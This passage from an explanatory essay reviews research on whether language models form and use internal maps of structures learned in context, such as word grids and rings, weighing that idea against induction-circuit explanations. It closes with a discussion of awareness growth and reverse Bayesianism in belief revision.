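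Gemini had to learn Kalamang's words from the prompt, but it already had the ability to translate. A Bayesian could describe this as inference over possible vocabularies, which are so numerous that almost all of them would have a tiny prior probability. The result for explanations may not hold for current models, because Gemini 1.5 Flash dates from 2024 and newer models are much better at reasoning from written rules.

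## Do models reorganize their internal representations to fit a new structure?

The experiments with changed labels gave familiar words new roles and measured how the models' answers changed. Researchers can also check whether the activations behind the answers change, and in at least one well-studied task they do. After a long enough prompt, a language model's activations for a set of familiar words start to mirror an arrangement of those words that exists only in the prompt. Researchers disagree about whether the model uses this arrangement to make its predictions or whether the arrangement is a by-product of copying from earlier text.

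### Tracing a graph

In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed 16 common words, such as "apple", "bird", "sand" and "math", at random on a four-by-four grid. They took a random walk across the grid, moving at each step to a random neighbor above, below, left or right. The prompt was the list of visited words. It did not mention a grid, and the words' usual meanings gave no clue to their positions. The model had to predict the next word, and any neighbor of the current word was a valid answer. Accuracy was the total probability the model gave to valid answers.

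They also placed words on a ring and on a hexagonal (honeycomb) lattice. For the ring, the prompt listed random pairs of neighbors instead of a walk.

Most of the experiments used Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers. Park and colleagues averaged the model's activations over each word's occurrences in the last 50 tokens, which gave one vector of 4,096 numbers per word. They plotted these vectors using principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the vectors differ most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they differ most. These two directions, the first two principal components, are the axes of the plot.

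With a short prompt, the positions of the words' activations were unrelated to the grid. By about 1,400 tokens, the activations after layer 26 formed a recognizable grid, with each word next to its neighbors, though the outer words were squeezed together. The change also built up from layer to layer. In one ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together in layer 6, as their meanings would suggest, but nearly opposite each other by about layer 26, matching their places in the ring.

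### Dirichlet energy

A plot of two components leaves out most of the 4,096 dimensions, so Park and colleagues also measured the fit with the Dirichlet energy:

E = Σ Aᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

Here hᵢ is the average vector for word i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j are neighbors and 0 otherwise. The sum counts every pair in both directions. The energy is low when neighbors have similar vectors.

Suppose three words form a row, with "bird" between "apple" and "car", and a single number represents each word. The last column of this table divides the energy, which is a sum over neighboring pairs, by the same sum over all pairs, including "apple" and "car". Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) normalize the energy this way in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*.

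| Apple | Bird | Car | Energy | Normalized energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1 | 50 | 0.96 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 0.33 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.33 |

The second arrangement fits the row much better than the first. The third is a smaller copy of the second, so its lower energy doesn't mean it fits better. If all three numbers were equal, the energy would be zero and the words would be indistinguishable. Park and colleagues therefore repeated their measurements on standardized activations, which can't shrink or collapse in this way. The results were similar but noisier.

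As the prompt grew, the energy fell and reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly. The same order appeared in smaller Llama and Gemma 2 models. Park and colleagues conclude that the model learns the structure first and can then predict valid steps. The order alone is weak evidence for this, because a longer prompt could cause both changes independently.

They also prove that if the activations minimize the energy without collapsing, their first two principal components match the graph's spectral embedding, a standard way to draw a graph with neighbors close together. The measured components matched this embedding closely for the grid and the ring, with cosine similarities of 0.93 to 0.95 (1 is a perfect match), but less closely for the hexagonal lattice, at about 0.75.

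### When the words already have an order

Unlike the 16 words on the grid, the days of the week are obviously related to each other, and language models are known to represent them in a circle. Park and colleagues shuffled the days, placed them on a new ring and listed random pairs of neighbors from it.

The old circle stayed in the first two principal components, and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth. The energy fell only in the third and fourth components. The model's predictions followed calendar order at first, soon stopped doing so, and followed the new ring after more pairs.

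The model added a new structure and kept the old one, so "reorganize" is slightly misleading here. The experiment also shows that the components with the most variation do not necessarily determine the predictions.

### Induction circuits as a rival explanation

A model could solve the task without any map. In *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, Arditi (2026) argues that Llama-3.1-8B uses an induction circuit. Gibson and colleagues found this copying mechanism in small transformers that generalized, and *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) had made it a leading explanation of in-context learning.

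The circuit's two types of attention head work one after the other. Suppose a prompt contains "apple bird" and later "apple" again. At "bird", a previous-token head attends one position back and records that the word before was "apple". At the second "apple", an induction head attends to the position with that record, which holds "bird", and raises the probability that "bird" comes next. In a random walk, every word that has followed "apple" is a neighbor of "apple", so copying always gives a valid next word. If several words have followed it, the circuit can divide the probability among them.

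To test this, Arditi ranked all 1,024 attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B by how strongly they showed each attention pattern on repeated random tokens. He then set the outputs of selected heads to zero and ran the grid task.

| Heads switched off | Approximate accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.90 |
| 32 random heads | 0.85 |
| Top 4 induction heads | 0.60 |
| Top 32 induction heads | 0.40 |
| Top 2 previous-token heads | below 0.60 |
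| Top 32 previous-token heads | 0.30 |

Accuracy was lower without the induction heads but kept rising as the prompt grew, while without the previous-token heads it stopped improving. The grid in the activations remained without the top 32 induction heads but disappeared without the top 32 previous-token heads.

Arditi's explanation is that previous-token heads create the grid by accident. They add information about the preceding word to the current word's activations, and in a random walk the preceding word is always a neighbor. Averaged over many occurrences, a word's vector becomes a mixture of its own vector and those of its neighbors:

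new vector = own vector + average of the neighbors' vectors

Arditi applied this formula once to 16 random vectors of 4,096 numbers each. The first two principal components of the original vectors showed no pattern, while those of the mixed vectors showed a clear grid.

The row of three words shows why this works. Long random vectors are almost perpendicular, so we can start with "apple" as (1, 0, 0), "bird" as (0, 1, 0) and "car" as (0, 0, 1). These are all equally far apart. After mixing, "apple" is (1, 1, 0), "bird" is (0.5, 1, 0.5) and "car" is (0, 1, 1). "Bird" is now exactly halfway between the other two, although nothing in the calculation represents a row.

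Individual activations in Llama-3.1-8B also fit this explanation. The activation for "math" tended to lie between the average position of "math" and that of the word before it, whether that was "plane" or "egg".

Park and colleagues had considered and rejected copying as an explanation. They compared Llama's accuracy with that of an ideal copier that answers perfectly after seeing the current word once, or twice in another version. For 25 words, they put the chance of having seen a given word within 50 tokens at 1 − (24/25)⁵⁰, or 87%. Llama's accuracy matched neither version of the copier. It rose slowly at first and then faster, and the turning point came later for larger graphs.

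This comparison rules out only an ideal copier. A circuit that needs several repetitions before it copies reliably would improve more slowly than an ideal copier, and on hexagonal lattices Llama was generally less accurate than both ideal copiers. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026), Kapl, Maile and colleagues ran the grid task on models with 360 million to 3 billion parameters and used similar curves only to mark when copying becomes possible.

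### Why does the grid appear so late?

Arditi acknowledges several gaps in his account. He studied only the four-by-four grid. His formula adds the preceding word's vector unchanged, but a real attention head transforms it and can lose much of its information. Real models also have many heads and layers. Finally, previous-token heads work from the start of the prompt, so the grid should appear early, but it becomes clear only after many tokens.

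Noisy averages can explain part of this delay, since a word must occur several times before its average reflects all its neighbors. But Park and colleagues averaged over a window of fixed length. Once the window is full, later averages include no more occurrences than earlier ones, yet the grid continues to improve.

Yang, Tanaka and Hu (2025) offer a fuller theory in *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations*. They describe the activations as a sum of patterns across the graph. A low-frequency pattern changes gradually between neighbors, such as one that increases from the left side of the grid to the right. A high-frequency pattern changes sharply, like a checkerboard of +1 and −1. Averaging over neighbors largely preserves the gradual pattern. On the checkerboard, each word's neighbors all have the opposite value, so adding their average to the word's own value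 gives zero.

In their theory, this repeats in every layer. Suppose each layer gives half its attention to earlier occurrences of the same word and half to earlier occurrences of its neighbors. If the neighbors' average in a pattern is 0.9 times the word's own value, each layer shrinks the pattern to 0.95 times its previous size. If the average is −0.5 times the word's own value, each layer shrinks the pattern to 0.25 times its previous size. After ten layers, 60% of the first pattern remains and about a millionth of the second. The patterns that change gradually between neighbors, which form the grid, therefore dominate the later layers.

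Prompt length matters because the heads in this theory attend to earlier occurrences throughout the prompt, not just to the preceding token. As they cover more of the walk, each word's vector gets closer to a fixed value. The upper bound on the remaining deviation shrinks as one over the square root of the position. This could explain why the grid appears late.

Yang and colleagues also explain why the energy falls without reaching zero. In Llama-3.1-8B, the total energy fell across the layers while the energy of the most gradual patterns rose. They therefore attribute the fall to the averaging, whereas Park and colleagues had suggested that the model searches for a low-energy arrangement. The averaging also explains the squeezed edges, because a random walk visits the outer words less often and the averages therefore give them less weight.

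The theory assumes the attention patterns rather than deriving them from training. Yang and colleagues report that these patterns cover more than 70% of the attention connections in a real model, which leaves a substantial part unexplained. The theory is also in some tension with Arditi's results. The words induction heads attend to are neighbors too, so these heads should help form the grid, but the grid remained without the top 32. Other heads may have been enough to form it.

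One successful prediction is weaker support than it seems. Yang and colleagues made 1% of the steps in a walk jump to a random word, and with a long enough prompt, the model's predictions no longer contained such errors. A circuit that only counts transitions would do the same, because by the time a word has appeared 60 times, typically at most one or two of its successors have been false.

### Does changing the grid change the predictions?

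Park and colleagues tested whether the grid affects the model's predictions or is only a by-product. In the activation of the last word in the prompt, they replaced the first two principal components with those of another word and left everything else unchanged. In the grid task, the model's top prediction was a neighbor of the other word 57% of the time, compared with 17% without the change. In the ring task, the figures were 61% and 20%. Replacing three components raised the success rates to 68% in the grid task and 77% in the ring task.

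The components evidently affect the predictions, and Park and colleagues describe their causal role as strong but incomplete. But this does not show that the model uses them as a map, because they also help to identify the current word. If the activation for "apple" becomes more like the one for "math", an induction head may look up what followed "math" earlier and predict a neighbor of "math".

Ransome (2026), in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, removed the grid's components from the activations. Accuracy fell from 89.4% to 69.5%, while removing three random dimensions had no effect (89.7%). Switching off the top 32 copying heads reduced accuracy to 28%, close to Arditi's figure for previous-token heads. Removing the grid's components and switching off the copying heads together reduced it to 20%, barely above the 18.8% expected from guessing among the 16 words.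 Ransome concludes that the geometry is a significant part of how the copying heads contribute to performance.

Removing random dimensions is a weak control. Three random dimensions out of 4,096 contain almost none of the differences between the words, whereas the first principal components contain the most. Removing the principal components therefore makes the words harder to tell apart, which would also impair copying. A stricter control would remove three other dimensions that distinguish the words equally well but do not form a grid.

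Ransome also found that the grid occupied similar dimensions whenever the same words had the same positions, but almost unrelated dimensions when those words were rearranged. This fits neighbor mixing, in which the neighbors' vectors determine the dimensions. A model with a general-purpose map would more plausibly use the same directions for left and right however the words were arranged.

### A grid and a ring in one prompt

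In *Belief or Circuitry*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) argue that Llama-3.1-8B both copies transitions and infers the overall structure. They built prompts from 100-token segments, each a walk on either a four-by-four grid or a 16-word ring, and varied the share of ring segments.

In one experiment, the grid and the ring used the same 16 words in different arrangements. When the two were equally common, both appeared in the activations, in different principal components. Kowalyshyn and colleagues argue that copying would instead produce a single blend of the two.

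That doesn't clearly follow. Principal components are always at right angles to each other, so the separation is partly a result of the method. Neighbor mixing might also preserve both structures. If each word's vector contains an average of its grid neighbors and its ring neighbors, the grid half reinforces patterns that change gradually across the grid, and the ring half does the same for the ring. Running Arditi's formula on both graphs at once would show whether this is enough to reproduce the plots.

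Their energy measurements do not support their account either. They report that normalized energy, where lower values mean a better fit, rose from 0.785 with a short prompt to 0.828 with 1,400 tokens. This change is in the wrong direction, though it is smaller than the reported uncertainty of ±0.076. On this scale, random vectors would score about 1.07 for a 16-word ring, and a perfect ring about 0.08. Both measured values therefore suggest a weak fit that did not improve, even though the ring became clearer in the two-dimensional plot.

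Their main causal evidence comes from activation patching. They ran the model on a grid prompt and a ring prompt that ended in the same word. They copied the activation at the final position from one run into the other and measured how far the predictions moved towards those of the run it came from. A score of 0 means no change, and 1 means a complete switch. The score was 0.60 when they patched after layer 16, 0.86 after layer 26 and 0.99 after layer 30.

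Only one layer remains after layer 30, so the activation at the final position must already contain most of the information about the next word. Transplanting it would transfer the prediction regardless of the mechanism that produced it. The result after layer 16 is more informative because half of the network still has to run, but some induction heads may already have done their copying by then.

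Kowalyshyn and colleagues tried to rule out copying by testing transitions that never occurred in the prompt receiving the patch. Patching also raised the scores of the words these transitions lead to, but only in late layers. Their measure, which is positive when it favors the structure of the patched-in run, was −2.81 after layer 16, 0.49 after layer 26 and 2.00 after layer 30. But these transitions did occur in the prompt that supplied the patch. A 1,400-token walk on the grid contains each of the grid's 48 possible steps about 29 times. An induction circuit could have learned the transitions there, and the patch would then carry over the finished prediction.

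The steering experiment avoids part of this problem. Kowalyshyn and colleagues subtracted the average activation on ring prompts from the average on grid prompts and added five times the difference to the activations on new ring prompts. This moved the predictions 45% of the way towards the grid, compared with 2% for a random vector of the same length and −1% for a vector computed from shuffled labels. So the activations contain a direction that separates the two kinds of prompt and affects the predictions.

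It is less clear whether this direction represents the grid structure itself. A random walk visits each central word of the grid twice as often as each corner word, but visits all the words of a ring equally often. If the words kept the same positions across prompts, the vector could work partly by favoring the central words, which also have more neighbors. The vector also had much less effect on transitions absent from the prompt, where knowledge of the overall structure would matter most.

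Kowalyshyn and colleagues fitted belief-dynamics curves to the model's behavior, and the fits suggest that it needs more evidence for the grid than for the simpler ring. A copying circuit could also produce this difference, since the grid has 48 possible steps to learn and the ring only 32. It remains plausible that the model both copies and infers the overall structure, but these experiments provide much better evidence for copying.

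Belief and circuitry are also less distinct than the paper's title suggests. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) proves that a two-layer induction circuit can add a constant to its count of each transition, so that transitions absent from the context keep some probability. A Bayesian with a broad prior over tables of transition probabilities would predict the same way. A copying circuit can therefore be Bayesian about individual transitions, but it lacks hypotheses about whole structures, such as grids and rings, that would let it infer one transition from others.

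### Other models and hidden structures

Lepori and colleagues found the geometry outside Llama too, in OLMo-2-13B and in Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, using grids and lines of 16 or 25 words. In some combinations of model and structure, the geometry formed early in the prompt and then deteriorated. They also found that the models could rarely use it for other tasks.

In *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma-2-27B on a six-by-six grid of words. With long prompts, the model gave higher scores to neighbors than to other words during a five-word walk, and it made almost no difference whether that walk had already appeared in the prompt. Hosseini and colleagues take this as evidence that the model does not rely on copying alone. But a 1,024-token prompt contains each of the grid's 120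 possible steps about eight or nine times, so the model could have copied each step separately.

Hosseini and colleagues' second task is a better test. It uses a hidden four-by-four grid in which each position stands for four related words, such as four animals or four foods. At each step of a walk through the grid, the prompt shows one of the four words at random. If the animals are next to the foods, any animal can follow any food. They left some of these pairs out of the prompt and tested the model on them. The model still favored the correct words, though less strongly than for pairs in the prompt.

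Copying exact pairs can't explain this result. The omission is also not strong evidence against a link. With 768 possible steps from word to word, each occurs fewer than three times on average in a 2,048-token prompt, so about 7% would be missing by chance. On an ordinary grid, however, if a walk visits a word with four neighbors 100 times, the chance that it never moves to a particular neighbor is less than one in a trillion. Leaving out that step would therefore lead even an ideal learner to conclude wrongly that the link doesn't exist.

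The model may still have used something simpler than a map. The four words at each position had similar meanings, so an attention head could use similarities learned in pretraining to attend to what followed similar words. Hosseini and colleagues also found that the path through activation space from one word to the next became straighter as the prompt grew, in step with the neighbors' scores. They did not alter the activations, so they can't say whether the straighter path helps the model.

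A harder structure is not by itself evidence against induction circuits. Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025), in *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, built sequences from shuffled chunks of random tokens, such as "b c a" and "c b a". The token that follows "c" depends on the chunk, so copying whichever token followed "c" earlier often gives the wrong answer. Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters still learned these sequences.

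Saanum and colleagues found induction heads in later layers that had learned to attend only to successors from the right kind of chunk. Switching off all induction heads reduced the two smaller models to chance performance. When they switched off a single head that attends to the previous token in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, an induction head in the next layer still attended to earlier successors but almost completely lost the ability to choose those from the right chunk. Previous-token heads can therefore pass on information about a wider context, and the circuit can do more than look up pairs.

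### How to tell a map from a by-product

The two explanations predict different distances between words. After one round of mixing on a large ring, direct neighbors have a squared distance of 1 (in units where the original vectors have length 1), and words two steps apart have a squared distance of 2.5. At three or more steps it stays at 3, because such words have no neighbors in common. By contrast, on a true circle of 16 words, opposite words are 1.8 times as far apart as words separated by three steps. A plot of two components can hide this difference, so the test needs the distances in all dimensions. Lepori and colleagues' second measure, the correlation between distances in the activations and distances on the graph, comes closer to such a test. Mixing in several layers would extend the by-product to more distant words, so evidence of distant structure would rule out only the simplest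 version of Arditi's account.

Another approach is to ask questions that copying can't answer. Hosseini and colleagues' hidden grid would be a stricter test if the four words at each position were unrelated, because the model would then have to learn from the prompt that they belong together. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026), the model has to name the word two rows away from a given word on a grid. The researchers excluded questions whose answer had appeared exactly two positions before or after the given word, so that the model could not copy it from that distance.

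The most direct test would remove the grid from the model's activations while keeping the information that copying needs. Researchers could change the activations of words throughout the walk, not just at the final position, so that each activation still identifies its own word and the preceding one. If the predictions stayed the same, the grid would be a by-product. If the model still repeated familiar transitions but could no longer infer missing ones, it must have been using the grid to infer them.

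## Can models use a structure they have met only in the prompt?

Someone who has grasped a new possibility can reason with it. For example, a person who realizes that a coin strictly alternates can predict the hundredth toss, or work out how the sequence would have gone if the first toss had been tails. If a language model's activations are arranged like a grid of words, but the model can only continue the walk through the grid in its prompt, the activations are weak evidence that it has grasped the grid.

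A better test is to ask the model a new kind of question about the same grid. Small open-weight models mostly fail this test, but some larger closed models do much better, especially after seeing similar problems solved.

### Deployable and inert representations

Lepori and colleagues call a representation deployable in a given context if it plays a causal role in the model's response to that context. It is inert there if researchers can decode it but the model does not use it. A flexibly deployable representation is also deployable in contexts other than the one that gave rise to it. *Context Is King* (2026), which studies orders and hierarchies that a prompt states outright, similarly counts a geometry as used only if the model's behavior and causal mechanics depend on it.

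By these definitions, the same grid can be deployable during the walk and inert afterwards. The interventions by Park and colleagues and by Kowalyshyn and colleagues changed the predicted next step of a walk, so they are evidence only about the walk.

### When the answer has to wait

Lepori and colleagues tested the four OLMo and Gemma models in which they had found the geometry. For each model and structure, they used the prompt length at which the activations best matched the structure, and ran the test with 1,000 random assignments of words to positions. In one condition, the walk was part of the model's own unfinished reply, and the model had to continue it. In the other, the walk was in the user's message and the model had to give the next word in its reply, so a few formatting tokens separated the walk from the answer.

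The models reliably named a valid neighbor when they could continue the walk directly, but often failed when they had to give the answer later. The geometry of their representations was about equally good in both conditions, and if anything slightly better when the models failed. Longer prompts of 1,500 tokens did not help. Lepori and colleagues conclude that the representations are largely inert.

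An induction circuit would produce the same pattern of success and failure. After formatting tokens, the current token is no longer a word from the grid, so the circuit has nothing useful to look up. The models may never have used the grid, even when they continued the walk correctly.

### Adaptive world modeling

The second task, adaptive world modeling, requires more than continuing the walk. The prompt contains a walk, followed by example pairs that all follow one rule, such as "move two steps down". The model then has to apply the rule to a new word. Here is a smaller version with nine words:

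| | Left | Center | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | apple | bird | car |
| Middle | sand | math | milk |
| Bottom | egg | plane | box |

The model sees only a walk, such as "apple, bird, math, sand", and never the table. The examples are "apple → egg" and "bird → plane", and the question is "car". The answer is "box", because "car", "milk" and "box" form a line parallel to the lines in the examples. The model has to work this out. It can't copy whatever tends to come two words after "car", because in a random walk that word is "math" a third of the time and "box" only a sixth.

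On the real four-by-four grid, the open-weight models got about 40% right, whether the rule was one step down or two. They did poorly in most other settings. For one-step rules, Lepori and colleagues calculate that a guesser who picked any neighbor seen in the walk would be right 33.3% of the time on the four-by-four grid, 31.2% on a five-by-five grid, 53.3% on a line of 16 words, and 52.1% on a line of 25 words.

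The one-step prompts contained ten examples, and no word is the answer to two questions, so a slightly smarter guesser could rule out neighbors that had already appeared as answers. That guesser would be right about 59% of the time on the four-by-four grid, well above the models' 40%.

For the two-step rule, the prompt contained six example pairs. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* points out, for the same design, that the six pairs and the question use up 13 of the 16 words. Guessing among the remaining three would be right 33.3% of the time, so the models' 40% is little evidence that they used the grid.

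Lepori and colleagues also checked whether the models had simply failed to understand the rule. When the prompt stated each word's coordinates, some models scored above 75% on the four-by-four grid with either rule. Those models could evidently infer a rule from examples, although stating the coordinates also makes the rule easier to see.

The words' activations also matched the grid less well in the example pairs, where the models needed the grid, than in the walk. Neighbor mixing, Arditi's explanation for the grid, would predict this, because a word in an example pair no longer follows one of its neighbors.

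The order of a transformer's layers may add to the problem. Layer 10 can use only what layer 9 and below have computed at earlier words. In Llama-3.1-8B, the grid became clear around layer 26 of 32, which leaves few layers that can use it. Lepori and colleagues suggest that special training, or interventions that make the information available to earlier layers, could partly solve the problem.

### Learning from other grids

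*Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* tried a simpler remedy, which was to put up to 32 solved problems in the prompt before the question. Each solved problem has its own walk, example pairs and answer. The words have different positions in every problem, so the model can't copy an answer from one to another. In nine models from seven families, accuracy rose with the number of solved problems. It also rose when the solved problems used structures of a different shape from the one in the question.

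Much of the improvement came from the models ruling out words that the prompt had already used, which left more of their answers among the three remaining words. The models also chose correctly among those three more often than the 33.3% expected from guessing. This second improvement was modest for Llama-3.2-3B and substantial for larger models.

The strongest result came from GPT-6.1-Terra, a closed OpenAI model, which passed 80% accuracy when given 32 solved problems. The researchers turned off its reasoning and limited its replies to 16 tokens, so it could not work out the grid in writing. Shuffling the walk in the question clearly lowered the accuracy of the three closed models in the study but made little difference to the Qwen3 models. The closed models must therefore have used the links in the walk. They learned a new arrangement of words from it, but on a familiar kind of structure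 and after many demonstrations of how to use that structure.

The solved problems did not improve the geometry. A linear probe, a simple decoder trained on the activations, recovered the links between words about equally well whether or not the prompt included solved problems. But the directions that encoded the grid changed, and the paper argues that the new directions are easier for the rest of the network to use.

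To test this, the researchers removed the grid's directions from the activations of three Qwen3 models on five structures, and compared the damage with the effect of removing the same number of random directions. Without solved problems, removing random directions did more damage in 14 of the 15 cases, which supports the claim that the grid was inert. With 16 solved problems, removing the grid did more damage in 9 of the 15 cases. The paper concludes that solved problems make the models rely more on the grid.

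This conclusion depends heavily on the random control. Random removal became less harmful in all 15 cases, while the damage from removing the grid increased in only eight. The solved problems may have made the models more robust in general and only slightly increased their use of the grid. The removal was also incomplete, since a new probe could still recover part of the grid afterwards.

### Does geometry go with success on other tasks?

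Hosseini and colleagues had found a straighter path through activation space in Gemma-2-27B on the word grid, and they asked whether it also accompanies other kinds of in-context learning. They measured straightness by the angle between successive steps of the path. Across five prompt lengths on the grid, straightening correlated at 0.99 with the scores of valid next words and at 0.87 with the gap between those scores and the scores of other words. These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because any two quantities that rise steadily with prompt length will correlate strongly over five points.

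The pattern did not hold on question-and-answer tasks, such as naming the capital of a country. As the prompt grew to eight examples, the path became straighter over the formatting between question and answer, but its straightness over the answer itself did not change. On riddles, the path over the answer was less straight with eight examples than with none. Hosseini and colleagues compare the model to a Swiss Army knife, with different mechanisms for different tasks. They analyzed only correct answers on the question-and-answer tasks, so they could not test whether the path is straighter when the model answers correctly than when it fails.

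Other measures do correlate with accuracy. In *Large language models reorganize representational geometry during in-context learning*, Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues (2026) had eight models classify sentences into two groups. They defined the groups by picking a direction in a model's own activations and splitting the sentences by whether they fell above or below the average along it. Accuracy correlated at 0.83 with how easily a straight boundary could separate the groups in the last layer, and at −0.87 with the number of dimensions over which each group was spread.

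The last layer feeds directly into the output, so groups that are well separated there are already close to being correct answers. The correlations therefore don't show that the geometry caused the success. A more informative finding is that the models learned groups based on the directions of greatest variation much better than groups based on minor directions, even with hundreds of examples. Pretraining had determined which distinctions were easy to learn. Xiong and colleagues also found that some simple learning algorithms got higher accuracy from the same activations than the models did, so the models didn't use all the information encoded in them.

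*Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) reports a smaller difference of the same kind. A decoder identified a hidden context from the activations with an accuracy of 0.794 in sessions where inference was present and 0.755 in sessions where it was absent. *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* reports causal analyses indicating that predictions depend on a set of concept-encoding directions in the middle to late layers. The structure of these directions persists across contexts, so it may come mostly from pretraining. If so, this evidence is compatible with the failures on newly invented grids.

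### Can written reasoning do the work instead?

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. This could get around the problem with layers, because anything a model writes re-enters the network at the first layer. If a model inferred a link and wrote "milk is below car", the text would then state that link, and even small models can use stated positions.

Lepori and colleagues tested this with OpenAI's GPT-5 models and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash. Each prompt contained a walk of 1,500 tokens or, for lines, 1,500 pairs of neighbors. A walk this long repeats every link many times, so a person could reconstruct the whole grid from it with pencil and paper. Several models did much better than the open-weight models on lines, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids.

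The two Gemini models answered almost perfectly when the prompt stated the coordinates, so they could apply the rule. When asked to describe the structure behind a walk, they often mentioned a grid of the right size. This test was easy, because a description counted as correct even if it put every word in the wrong place. Most of the closed models could also name a valid next word. The difficult step seems to be combining many known links into one consistent map. Even when the prompt gave the size of the grid and explained that the examples mapped one position to another, the models still made mistakes.

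More reasoning did not always help. Limiting Gemini 2.5 Pro to 128 tokens of reasoning usually made it worse, but turning reasoning off in Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes made it much better, especially at naming the next word on a line. Lepori and colleagues speculate that Flash then had to rely on its hidden representations and avoided errors in its written reasoning.

A model can also state the right information in its written reasoning without using it in its answer. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) compared reasoning models with people at learning how an unfamiliar environment works. Even when a model wrote in its reasoning that new observations contradicted the rules it had learned earlier, its predictions tended to follow the old rules.

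None of these studies tested the models of late 2026 with full reasoning, but GPT-6.1-Terra's result without it suggests that they would do considerably better than the models of 2025. A model that can run code could also write a short program to count the links and reconstruct the grid. If it could then answer new questions from the map it had written, that map would be flexibly deployable, as a sketch on paper is for a person who can't hold the whole grid in mind. This would not show that the geometry in the model's activations was deployable.

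## How does updating differ from becoming aware of new possibilities?

Updating changes how probable someone considers the possibilities they already have in mind, while awareness growth adds new ones. The two can be hard to tell apart in practice, because a new idea can often be described as a more detailed version of an old one. Philosophers and economists disagree about whether awareness growth needs its own rules.

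### Why conditioning needs a fixed set of propositions

Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, divide conditioning into two principles. Someone who learns A becomes certain of A, and their probabilities for everything else, given A, stay as they were:

new P(B | A) = old P(B | A) = old P(A and B) / old P(A)

Updating on A sets the new probability of B to the old probability of "A and B" divided by the old probability of A. Someone who had never thought of B has no old probability for "A and B", so they cannot calculate the new probability this way.

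Conditioning can't add a possibility that the prior left out, just as it can't raise a prior of zero. A forecaster who has considered only rain, with a probability of 0.6, and dry weather, with 0.4, has no probability left for snow. Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, observe that new information can only shrink a Bayesian's universe of possibilities, whereas in ordinary life people's universe also expands.

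Never having thought of something is different from giving it a probability of zero. Piermont (2021) points out in *Unforeseen Evidence* that if an event is unforeseen, so is its complement. Someone who gives "the coin strictly alternates" a probability of zero is certain that it doesn't, while someone who has never thought of alternation has no opinion either way.

Karni and Vierø illustrate the difference with two historical cases. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, and mosquitoes carrying yellow fever bred in the water. Karni and Vierø treat the link between mosquitoes and yellow fever as one that people could have conceived of but believed impossible. Columbus, however, could not have included the discovery of a new continent among the possible outcomes of his voyage. Conditioning can't produce the right belief in either case,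 but only Columbus's case is awareness growth.

### Learning, working out and conceiving

Someone who realizes that they might be living in a computer simulation has become aware of a new possibility. Suppose they then follow an argument that, under certain assumptions, they probably are in one. They now assign a higher probability to being in a simulation because they have worked out a consequence of ideas they already had, which is a logical update. If they later saw a message from whoever runs the simulation, they would be learning from evidence in the ordinary way.

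Awareness growth and logical updates often occur together. Someone who has thought of simulations only as something like video games may realize that scientists might run simulations to study the past. Their awareness has grown, because they now distinguish a new kind of simulation within a possibility they already knew. If they conclude that simulations are more probable than they had thought, they have also made a logical update. Learning Newtonian physics also combines the two. Most people would never have thought of the exact law F = ma, but some may already have imagined an object that keeps moving forever in a vacuum and considered it improbable.

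Becoming aware of a new possibility does not always require a new forecast. Suppose a forecaster estimates the chance of regime change in a country from how often it has happened elsewhere. A natural disaster then brings down the government, a possibility the forecaster had never imagined. If some of the past cases also involved disasters, the estimate already included that risk.

### Refinement and expansion

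Steele and Stefánsson distinguish two forms of awareness growth with the example of someone going to the cinema. The film may be in French or German and may be a thriller or a comedy, which gives four possibilities. In refinement, the person realizes that the language may be easy or difficult, so each possibility splits in two, making eight. In expansion, the person instead realizes that the film could be a drama, which adds two possibilities to the original four.

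Both forms occur in Karni and Vierø's model, where a state specifies the consequence of every available act. Two acts with two possible consequences give 2² = 4 states. Discovering a third consequence expands these to 3² = 9. Discovering a third act instead of a third consequence gives 2³ = 8 states, because each old state splits into two, one for each consequence of the new act.

### Keeping the old ratios

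Karni and Vierø propose a rule that they call reverse Bayesianism. When awareness grows, the ratio between the probabilities of any two old, mutually exclusive possibilities should stay the same:

new P(A) / new P(B) = old P(A) / old P(B)

If the forecaster thinks of snow and gives it a probability of 0.1, the remaining 0.9 is split between rain and dry weather in the old ratio of 3 to 2. The probability of rain drops from 0.6 to 0.54, and that of dry weather from 0.4 to 0.36. If the forecaster then learns that it won't snow, conditioning restores 0.6 and 0.4. For refinement, the rule leaves the old probabilities unchanged, so if rain is split into light and heavy rain, their probabilities must add up to 0.6.

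Karni and Vierø derive the rule from assumptions about choice. One is that a new possibility should not change someone's preference between two bets if both bets pay the same when that possibility occurs. The rule does not determine how probable snow should be. They reply that ordinary Bayesianism similarly leaves the choice of prior open.

### When a new idea is evidence about old ones

Steele and Stefánsson argue that the ratios should sometimes change. Suppose a man's partner says she is working late, but he sees her enter his best friend's house. He becomes convinced they are having an affair. Another friend suggests that they may be planning a surprise birthday party, which had not occurred to him. An affair now seems less probable relative to the two just being close friends, although he had already thought of both possibilities.

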